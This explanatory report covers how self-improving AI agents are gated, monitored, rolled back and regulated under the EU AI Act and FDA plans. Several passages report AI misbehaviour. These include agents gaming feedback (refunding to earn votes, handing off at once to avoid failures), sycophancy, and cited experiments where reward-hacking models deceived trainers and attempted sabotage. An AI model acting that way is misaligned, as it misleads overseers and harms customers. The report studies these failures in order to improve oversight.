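Dwork and colleagues limit the leak with an algorithm called Thresholdout. It compares a measurement on the training data with the same measurement on the hidden test data. If the two are close, it reports the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ, it reports the hidden result with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy results, it stops reporting results altogether.

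A gate can reveal even less by reporting only whether a candidate passed. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, calculate how large a hidden set must then be. Let T be the number of decisions, k the most updates the gate may accept, K the number of categories, and ε the permitted error in each score. With two versions tested at each decision, the number of cases per category is

n = [k ln(T + 1) + ln(4KT/δ)] / (2ε²)

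For 100 decisions, ten acceptances, six kinds of complaint, a 5-point error and a total risk of 5%, this gives (46.2 + 10.8)/0.005, or about 11,400 cases of each kind. Using fresh cases for every decision would take about 216,000 of each kind, by the same kind of bound. The reused set can be much smaller because the developer learns only which attempts passed, which limits the number of ways the run could have gone.

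Hiding the test questions from the model that edits the prompt does not by itself stop a test from overstating an update's gain. Hamm and Zhang reused the same ten questions per category and kept any prompt that scored higher. This overstated the gain by 6.8 points when the editing model could see the questions and by 4.6 points when it could not. With 40 questions per category, they found no clear overstatement in either case.

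The shop can also set aside a few cases just to measure progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that were not used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, though an error of that size could still hide an ordinary improvement.

### Approvals that add up to a decline

If an approval test allows each update to be slightly worse than the last, performance can keep declining over many approved updates. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. New drugs can become steadily less effective if each is tested only for being nearly as good as the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) examines the same risk in diagnostic software.

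One simulation tracked a diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was approved if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 points. Each proposed update raised one measure by 1.25 points and lowered the other by 2.5, so it passed. The measure that fell alternated from one update to the next, and after two updates both were 1.25 points lower than at the start.

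When the gate compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates on average. Specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715.

Comparing every proposal with the original version prevents most of that decline but allows a different one. In another simulation, the proposals first improved, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows final specificity in both simulations.

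| Version the update must match | Steady decline | Rise, then swings |
|---|---|---|
| None, because updates are not allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Checking against every approved version worked well in both cases but slowed learning. When each proposal was a real 4-point improvement, specificity averaged 0.753 over the run with this rule and 0.770 with checks against only the last version.

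Feng and colleagues also found that limiting errors over an unlimited period leaves too little allowance to approve good updates later. They therefore limited errors within a moving window of 15 rounds and suggested a full expert review every couple of years.

Average scores can hide a decline in one skill. Hamm and Zhang let a small Qwen model repeatedly edit a prompt for six kinds of mathematics problem. Under two rules that checked only the average, accuracy on at least one kind fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered accuracy on simple geometry from 29% to 8%.

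Later edits repaired all of these losses, so a test of the final prompt would have missed them. But in a live service, customers would have used the damaged versions before the repairs.

Checking each category against its starting level, or against its best level so far, prevented such losses in all 30 runs. The average gain was smaller with these checks, at 37 points with the starting level and 34 with the best level, compared with 44 when the program kept any prompt that raised the average.

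Comparing each category with the previous version also prevented large losses, but those runs had only about four accepted edits. In longer simulations with strongly conflicting tasks, that rule let a category fall by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs. Comparing with the fixed starting level or the best level let this happen in fewer than 1%.

None of these rules protects a behaviour that nobody measures, such as the sycophancy that OpenAI's offline tests did not track.

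### When to raise the standard

Ma and Wu give an example of what a gate can miss when it compares every candidate with the original version. An agent's success rate on a task rises from 0.30 to 0.90, then an update lowers it to 0.26. If the gate allows a fall of 5 percentage points from the original rate, the minimum passing rate is always 0.25. The gate therefore accepts the last update, even though that update erases all of the agent's gain on the task.

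Their remedy is certified reference promotion. After accepting an update, the gate makes it the new reference for an old skill only if the lower end of the confidence interval is at least zero, which is strong evidence that the update is no worse than the old reference. The version at 0.90 would easily qualify, so the next candidate would have to reach 0.85, and the gate would reject the one at 0.26. Promotion needs no extra test cases because it uses the interval the gate has already computed.

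This rule also prevents bio-creep, in which small declines add up because each update is compared with a slightly worse reference. If a skill shows no change in 117 pairs, the lower end of the interval is about −0.05. The update can pass, but it does not become the reference for that skill, so later updates are still compared with the same reference.

Promotion cannot protect an improvement too small for the test to confirm. If success rises from 0.30 to 0.33 without confirmation, the minimum stays at 0.25. Each reference also requires storage and test runs, and if the shop deletes a skill's reference, that skill loses its protection. Ma and Wu's simulation did little to test the rule, because success was often close to 100% as soon as the robot learned a task.

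Like the anchor gate, promotion can protect a bad habit. If the shop counts five-star ratings as success, an agent that earns them by refunding undamaged chairs could become the new reference.

### Fixed samples and continuous monitoring

Ma and Wu's calculations hold only if the shop chooses the number of pairs in advance and decides once. If staff check the results every day and stop as soon as the candidate is ahead, it is more likely to pass by luck.

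Some tests allow continuous monitoring. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary £1 and ignores pairs in which both versions do equally well. It multiplies the money by 1.5 each time the candidate wins a pair and by 0.5 each time it loses. The gate accepts the candidate if the total reaches £20.

If the candidate is no better than the deployed version, each bet is at best fair, since (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20, however often staff check the total. Eight straight wins are enough to reach £20, because 1.5⁸ = 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

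The size of the bet affects which improvements can pass. A candidate that wins 60% of the decisive pairs is a real improvement, but with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 the money tends to shrink, because the average logarithm of the multiplier is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.5 = −0.03. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the money tends to grow and reaches £20 after about 150 decisive pairs. Wu and colleagues avoid guessing the right size by dividing the starting money among several bet sizes and adding up the results.

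ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts, reusing the same 40 questions. One prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by about 57 points. A greedy rule that kept every higher-scoring edit made 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no real gain. The betting test removed only the harmful instruction and used 18% fewer evaluations. A paired test with a fixed sample made the same correct decision, so continuous monitoring helped here mainly by allowing the test to stop early.

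A fixed sample is simpler when testing takes little time. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and compared each candidate with its predecessor on 25,000 randomly drawn images. In the first comparison, only the candidate was right on 3,941 images and only its predecessor on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the test only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the existing version on 405, so the gate kept the existing version. Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with hours for training. Stopping early would save much more time at the furniture shop, where staff may have to judge every reply.

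### Does a stricter test improve the final agent?

Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve complete runs. With 16 reused questions, a rule that chose a candidate on half of them and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule calibrated on earlier runs finished 2.1 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. On a question-sorting task, a conventional paired test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points with a smaller model and 12.3 with a larger one.

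A possible reason is that greedy acceptance becomes cautious by accident. Once a lucky instruction scores high on the reused questions, later candidates have to beat that score. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect. ZayxShawn's planted improvement was also far larger than most real ones, so a small test could easily confirm it.

Wu and colleagues' simulations suggest that the value of strict testing depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. In one simulation, a program chose settings for numerical calculations. Without a confirmation test, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, while none of the 2,000 runs with the test did. The test also raised final success from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it required 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing every change at 5%, with no shrinking shares, worked equally well and needed slightly fewer comparisons.

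In other simulations, shrinking the shares reduced the proportion of runs with any wrong approval from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the wrong approvals it prevented were of updates that made no difference, and final performance was lower because the gate also rejected useful updates. The shop might therefore save its strictest test for updates that could do serious damage, such as one that lets the agent approve refunds on £2,000 sofas, and accept more risk with updates to the wording of an apology.

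Even a good test covers customers as they were before the update, and the update may change who comes and what they expect. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) tries to correct a continuously monitored test for the changes that an update causes. Sengupta combines statistical methods that each have proofs, but does not prove that the combination is safe. The shop would therefore still need to compare the old and new versions after release, starting with a small share of its customers.

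## How are learning loops run, watched and reversed in production?

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trains a customer-service agent for food-delivery orders in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four smaller Gulf states. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the complete learning loop, which includes comparing agents on live customers.

The service had been using GPT-5.4, but Meituan wanted a smaller model that would cost less and that it could update on its own schedule. Meituan trained Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion parameters, to imitate a filtered set of past conversations. This version, V0, began serving some customers in July 2026. Meituan then used V0's mistakes to train V1, and repeated the process for four more rounds.

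### Finding the cause of a failure

Inspection runs around the clock. A screening model ranks live conversations by how suspicious they look. Close review takes a lot of resources, so the system forwards only the most suspicious conversations for it, along with some borderline ones and a sample that scored low or came from rare situations. That sample may reveal kinds of failure that the screening model does not yet detect.

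One model then writes up each case with its evidence, and an independent reviewer challenges the write-up. Neither sees which model handled the conversation or how anyone rated it. If the evidence is incomplete, the case stays undecided and is not used for training.

In one confirmed failure, a customer paid for desserts from one restaurant, but the agent reported on an older order from another. When the customer corrected it, the agent showed the same wrong order again. In another conversation, a frustrated customer demanded a refund and the agent kept asking which order it was for. The reviewer judged this correct because the service rules allowed no other reply until the customer picked an order. The reviewer could not have distinguished the two cases from a low rating alone.

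A confirmed failure does not always mean that the model should change. In the dessert case, the tool that identifies the current order had also returned the wrong one. An attribution step therefore assigns each failure a cause:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The model's own decision | Train the model |
| Wrong or ambiguous instructions | Rewrite the instructions |
| A faulty tool or surrounding software | Repair the software |
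| A mistaken inspection | Discard the verdict and recalibrate the inspection |
| An outage or missing record | Restore the service and record no verdict |

Where possible, the system replays the conversation and changes one part at a time. If the agent succeeds when the tool returns the right order, the tool was probably at fault. Without this step, the furniture shop's agent could learn to work around a broken order database, then make mistakes after somebody repaired it.

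### Correcting one decision

When the model caused the failure, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, because everything after it follows from a mistake that a corrected agent would not have made. An outside model then writes the smallest change that would fix the decision, using only what the agent could have known at the time. For example, suppose a tool reported only that a courier had not collected an order, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair can remove that claim, but it can't add a status that emerged later. A separate verifier accepts or rejects each repair.

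The training method, on-policy self-distillation, uses two copies of the agent. The student reads the conversation up to the mistake and writes a new reply. The teacher, a frozen copy, reads the same conversation plus the diagnosis and the repair. At each word of the student's reply, the program compares the probabilities the two copies give to possible words and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

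The comparison is a KL divergence limited to the teacher's 32 likeliest words. Suppose the next word could be "check" or "refund". The student gives them 30% and 70%, while the teacher, with the diagnosis in its prompt, gives them 80% and 20%. The penalty for that word is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53

Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two copies nearly match and the penalty is close to zero. Training therefore changes little of the agent's behaviour, which is useful when there are few examples, as in the last round, which used only 280 repairs.

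Jiang and colleagues chose not to train on customer satisfaction, because ratings are sparse and may reflect a late courier or cold food.

### The tests before release

Each candidate is tested on 559 simulated cases, which software compiles from the current service rules and then freezes. The simulated customer is given only the information a real one would have seen, and a separate program keeps the order records. If the agent says it issued a refund but didn't, the records do not change and the case fails.

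The inspection procedure then searches the same simulated conversations for faults that the pass mark ignores, such as poor language. The combined score gives both results equal weight:

S = ½ [cases passed + (100 − confirmed failures)]

Both figures are percentages. A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. It then serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and a person decides whether to approve it.

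The table shows all six versions. Satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4 over the same days.

| Version | Cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Satisfaction against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
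| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |

Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures fell to less than half of GPT-5.4's. The share of cases passed rose slightly but stayed below GPT-5.4's. The last two differences in satisfaction could be due to chance, which suggests that customers liked the two models about equally. Full replacement would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

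The agent seems to have learned something from its own failures that it had not learned from imitation. V0 passed far more cases than the untrained Gemma model, which passed 79.0%, but its rate of confirmed failures was also higher than Gemma's 5.59%.

The promotion rule is less strict than it sounds. One simulated case accounts for about 0.09 points of the combined score, so V4 leads V3 by little more than one case, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. V1 scored higher than V0 while its satisfaction gap widened, although there were few ratings in those weeks. The paper states no numerical threshold for the live comparison, and V1, V2 and V3 each became the basis for the next version while customers still preferred GPT-5.4.

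For the final round, Meituan trained four variants of V4 that differed in how they compared student and teacher. They scored 94.56, 95.07, 95.80 and 96.07 on the same 559 cases, and the highest-scoring variant became V5. Two scored below V4, so the gate would have stopped them. Picking the best of four probably makes V5 look slightly better than it is, as it did for the prompts when Hu and Tang let models choose their own.

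### Two updates that ruined the agent

Jiang and colleagues also tried two standard training methods on the same repairs, again starting from V4. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the repaired reply, the model issued tool calls without stopping. It failed a check on a single case and never reached the full test.

Preference optimisation raises the probability of the repaired reply relative to the wrong one. The resulting agent handed customers to human staff in its first turn and passed only 15.1% of cases. Its rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, slightly lower than V5's, because an agent that hands over immediately has few chances to make a mistake. A gate based only on failures would have ranked it above V5. Cursor's coding agent had similarly avoided risky edits by asking questions.

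Jiang and colleagues blame the small number of repairs, since imitation had worked in the first round with about fifty times as much data. That is plausible, but they report only one result for each method, at one training budget. Smaller training steps or fewer passes over the data might have kept either method from failing. They did not test training with rewards.

### How much help the loop needs

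CARE relies on outside help at most stages. An external frontier model screens conversations, writes up and reviews the cases, and assigns causes. In the reported rounds, GPT-5.6-Sol proposed the repairs. Engineers fix tools and instructions, staff may review undecided cases, and a person approves every release. Jiang and colleagues describe CARE as "self-improving in its weights and training experience, not autonomous". They kept the diagnosis outside the agent so that the agent would not reinforce its own errors.

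This makes the outside model's accuracy crucial, but the paper does not report it. Nobody has published how often attribution finds the right cause, or how well the confirmed failures match human judgments in the service's several languages. The failure rate is a lower bound because it excludes failures the screening model misses. The same inspection procedure chooses the lessons and supplies half of the promotion score. The two uses never share cases, but if the procedure overlooks a kind of failure, training won't correct it and that half of the score won't count it.

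Jiang and colleagues list other limitations. They have not measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. The software around the model changed between versions, so the trend across versions is not due to training alone. They test each candidate only on the current service rules, so they would not notice if it lost the ability to follow older ones. The cost saving does not account for spending on research and extra staff.

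### Releasing in stages

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends that changes to an agent be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". The stated reasons are that noisy feedback can make an agent worse and that a bad automatic update reaches every customer at once.

In November 2026, Microsoft published a workflow for its Foundry platform that follows the same principle. Software scores live conversations, and people check the labels on a sample of them. An optimiser then searches for better instructions, tool descriptions or models. An engineer reviews the proposed change, which must also pass tests on cases the optimiser never used. Both companies sell tools for these steps, and neither company's guidance includes results, so it is evidence only of what suppliers recommend.

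The usual next step is a canary release, in which a small share of customers gets the new version first. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant whose developers first replayed requests through the new system while the old one still answered customers. They then gave the new system a little live traffic and expanded by region and language. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes trying new ways of working in new, low-traffic services before extending them to busy ones.

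The recommended first stage of a rollout is usually a few per cent of traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends 1% to 5%. Microsoft's training page *Implement progressive deployment strategies* suggests 5% for 24 hours, then 25%, 50% and 100% over several days.

At 5% of the furniture shop's 10,000 daily conversations, the candidate handles 500 a day. If it wrongly refunds an expensive sofa once in 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing no such refund is 61% on the first day but only 3% over a whole week at 5%. Votes would help even less, since a voting rate of 0.6% yields three a day. The shop therefore has to base the length of each stage on the rarest mistake it needs to catch.

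Direct evidence on canaries is mixed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested them with ordinary prediction models on 13 data streams. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the net result on 11 streams, presumably because the canary held back good updates while the data kept changing. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. But the experiments gave every wrong prediction the same penalty, so they left out the rare, serious mistakes that a canary is best placed to contain.

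### What to watch

Ordinary health checks miss most of what can go wrong. As Microsoft points out, a new prompt can change an agent's answers completely while response times and error rates stay the same. The shop needs signals about behaviour and results. Suppose these are its figures over eight weeks of nightly training:

| Signal | Launch | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, as a share of votes | 70% | 74% | 79% |
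| Fair solutions in a random sample of 200 conversations, checked against order records | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Refunds, as a share of solutions | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Different solutions per 100 complaints | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| KL divergence of the refund decision from launch | 0 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

The votes, which are the proxy, improve throughout, while the checked sample, which comes closest to the true objective, gets worse. It goes from 12 points above the votes at launch to 10 points below them by week 8. The gap at launch means little because the two percentages measure different things, but the 22-point swing is a strong sign that the agent is learning to please voters at the shop's expense.

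The sample gives a late warning, though, because a two-point fall by week 4 could easily be chance in 200 conversations. The refund rate covers about 70,000 conversations a week, so a six-point rise is almost certainly real. Action rates like this one react early, but they can't show whether the extra refunds were wrong, since a bad batch of chairs would also have raised the refund rate.

The shop could separate the two explanations by leaving a random 2% of its customers with the launch version. If refunds rise in both groups, the chairs or the customers have changed, but if they rise only for the learning agent, training is the likelier cause. The drawback is that a few customers keep an older agent. Meituan used its comparison with GPT-5.4 for the same purpose, though that comparison will end if GPT-5.4 is retired.

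The feedback pipeline needs its own alarms. AWS advises teams to track how much feedback arrives and how quickly, because a fault can block improvement without anyone noticing. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* recommends sending any report of dangerous behaviour directly to an urgent review queue, so that reviewers don't miss it among routine alerts.

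Teams may have to build much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 software frameworks for training language models with rewards. Thirteen include some way to validate a model's abilities, five help teams accept or reject versions of a model, and none includes a way to audit risks such as unsafe behaviour.

### When to roll back

The shop should choose its triggers before the release, while nobody has a stake in the candidate. Some events, such as a refund above the agent's permitted limit, need to occur only once. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that no task score should make up for breaking such a rule. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists leaked data and abnormal tool-call patterns among the triggers for a canary.

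Triggers based on rates cause false alarms. If the shop checks five signals every four hours, it makes 30 checks a day. If the checks are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the shop would roll back a harmless update on 26% of days. It could wait for two breaches in a row before rolling back, or use a statistical test that allows continuous monitoring.

A real alarm can also have a cause that rollback won't fix. Microsoft's workflow first checks for a tool outage, a change in what customers ask for, or a change in the grader, any of which can lower scores even if the agent hasn't changed.

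If the agent is at fault, the shop must decide which version to restore. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends a version that the team has explicitly marked as good, because the previous one might be an hour old and unproven. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, when the version it restored was also too flattering. AWS also sets a target of restoring the version in under five minutes and advises teams to rehearse every quarter. If logs record each part of the system separately, as in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, operators can roll back the faulty part alone.

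If the loop keeps running after the old agent is restored, the next training run will use the same feedback and could produce the same fault again. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining after a rollback, with rules that depend on the cause. If the data were corrupt, the block stays until they are clean or a long time limit expires. If the new model simply performed worse, a severe drop in performance can lift the block early. In one follow-up test, these rules allowed learning to resume where a single fixed waiting period did not.

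After a reward hack, operators may need to restore an older version than the symptoms suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to exploit rewards in coding tasks later deceived their trainers and attempted sabotage. Restoring a version from before the hack may therefore be safer than correcting the reward and continuing to train the current one, though the experiments did not compare these options.

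### What remains after a rollback

Rollback restores the agent's configuration, but Lonkar notes that it cannot undo irreversible actions in the outside world. Suppose a faulty candidate wrongly refunds £80 in one conversation in ten. At 5% of traffic, that costs the shop £4,000 a day, and at full traffic it costs £80,000. Restoring the old version stops further losses but recovers none of the money. It also doesn't retract a promise made to a customer, or advice to ignore a wardrobe that might tip over.

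The faulty version's effects also remain in the loop. Its conversations are in the training store, its lessons may be in memory, and the customers it overpaid may now expect the same again. If the records show which version produced each conversation and lesson, staff can remove the faulty version's before training resumes, but they can't reset what customers expect. LinkedIn's system similarly keeps long-term knowledge in numbered versions, so operators can restore it along with the prompt.

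The shop can delay its most expensive actions so that staff have time to cancel them. If it holds every refund above £500 for a day, staff who catch a bad update that afternoon can still stop the payments. The delay also means that customers with genuine claims wait a day longer for their money.

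## What does the law require of systems that keep learning?

The furniture shop can decide for itself how to test an update and when to roll one back. Companies have less freedom when their AI systems help decide who gets a job or how doctors treat a patient. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty aimed specifically at feedback loops, but that duty does not apply yet. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to an AI medical device in advance.

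### The EU duty on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to address any such feedback loop with "appropriate mitigation measures".

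Suppose the shop builds a second agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and retrains it every month on managers' ratings of the people they hired. If the agent wrongly ranks older applicants low, managers hire few of them, so the next month's data contain little evidence that could correct the mistake. One mitigation would be to interview a random tenth of applicants regardless of rank, so that managers still hire and rate some of the people the agent undervalues.

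The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it also becomes a provider. A customer who retrains a hiring agent could therefore take on the same duty.

The article does not set a numerical limit or require any particular test, rollback plan or human approval. The word "biased" is also open to interpretation. It clearly fits the hiring agent but may not fit an agent that learns to flatter everyone equally. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret these provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify legal challenges and shortcomings in them.

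Other parts of Article 15 cover some of what this clause leaves out. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life. That requirement should apply to a collapse caused by stale data, even if biased outputs played no part. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, so a provider whose agent changes every month presumably has to keep updating that figure. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against people trying to manipulate the training data, as hostile voters might.

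Technical standards should eventually make these duties more precise. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, the law will presume that a company following it meets the matching obligation. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) said the EU's standardisation committee still needed time to finish the standards. Without them, each provider has to judge for itself how much mitigation is appropriate.

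### When the duty applies

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as the hiring agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. No provider therefore has to comply with Article 15(4) as of December 2026.

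### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Providers assess most standalone systems themselves, including hiring tools, but an outside certification body must assess most AI medical devices.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

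Applied to the hiring agent, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | Planned in the original assessment? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, with accuracy inside the documented range | Yes | No |
| Monthly retraining, after which accuracy falls far below that range | The retraining, but not the result | Probably |
| A new layout for the results page | No, but it does not affect compliance or purpose | No |
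| Using the agent to choose whom to dismiss | No, and it is a new purpose | Yes |

The second row matters most for a learning loop. The exception covers planned changes in performance, so a plan consisting only of "retrain every month on managers' ratings" would probably not cover the resulting behaviour. The provider would have to state in advance how much the behaviour may change, then check that each update stays within those limits. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the regulation does not specify how detailed such a plan must be.

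### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The agency's guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps them:

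- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will apply them, and whether every device will get the same update. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks set in advance, and the release itself, including how users will learn of the update. The FDA also suggests considering how to monitor the device afterwards and whether to plan for rollback.
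- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the original device with a version containing each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The guidance is not binding, and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes the plans as fully optional. But a manufacturer that has an authorised plan must follow it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seize devices or seek an injunction.

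### Two changes to a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity to real emergencies must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

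The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device's sensitivity is 92% and the margin is 2 percentage points. Every update then has to show a sensitivity of at least 90%, however many updates came before it. Comparing each update with the original device prevents bio-creep, in which small permitted declines add up.

In the permitted case, the retrained model passes both tests. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

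In the excluded case, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The plan did not include prediction or a way to test it, so the manufacturer needs a new FDA review, even though it followed the retraining protocol and the software may well have become more useful.

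A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the change needs a new review too.

The FDA applies a similar safeguard when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with one already on the market. The manufacturer must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without the changes later made under the marketed device's plan. The manufacturer can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

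### Do authorised plans cover continuous learning?

In principle they can. An FDA official confirmed at the agency's January 2025 webinar that the guidance applies to devices whose models update automatically. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) listed what the agency would probably consider in such a plan, including how specific the changes can be, what limits apply to automatic updates and how the manufacturer will monitor performance across sites.

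Public evidence suggests that manufacturers update medical AI in planned, separate steps. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for managing changes to medical AI, reports that they generally lock their models after authorisation and validate any later change under controlled conditions. There seems to be no clear public example of an authorised plan that lets a device keep retraining itself in use.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works for a locked model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The manufacturer also checked that the update was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for any subgroup of patients. Because this check compares each update with the version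 before it, it could still allow bio-creep within a subgroup.

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan of any kind. For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The figures are from academic researchers, not an official count.

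*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025, so use is growing. Any count is approximate, because the FDA's database didn't match the device's public summary for nine of the 34. The summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and no preset level of drift that would trigger retraining, so outsiders can't tell from them how closely manufacturers watch their devices between updates.

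The FDA advises that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites, which may help explain why frequent updates are rare. A device that changed every night would need a steady supply of such data, or would have to reuse the same cases, which would eventually make its scores unreliable.

### Who approves an update, and on what evidence

| | EU AI Act | FDA plan |
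|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan | Usually the provider for standalone systems; an outside body for most medical devices | The FDA |
| Who approves an update within the plan | The provider | The manufacturer |
| Evidence | Technical documentation of the planned changes and performance, with no set level of detail | Results that meet preset criteria, obtained by preset methods |
| What triggers a new review | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A significant change that the plan omits, or that the manufacturer makes by another method |

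Neither system requires a regulator to approve every update. They differ mainly in who checks the limits before learning starts. The FDA can reject a pass mark that is too lenient, whereas the provider of a hiring agent in the EU would usually set the mark and assess itself against it. A provider that chose a bad proxy reward could therefore also choose a test with the same faults, though good standards would reduce that risk.

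In the EU, a separate Medical Device Regulation also governs changes to medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that an update may count as a significant change under that law and require a new assessment, and that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that do not change. The proposed reform would add change control plans to the regulation. These plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee, but much of a learning system's usefulness comes from changes the manufacturer cannot foresee.

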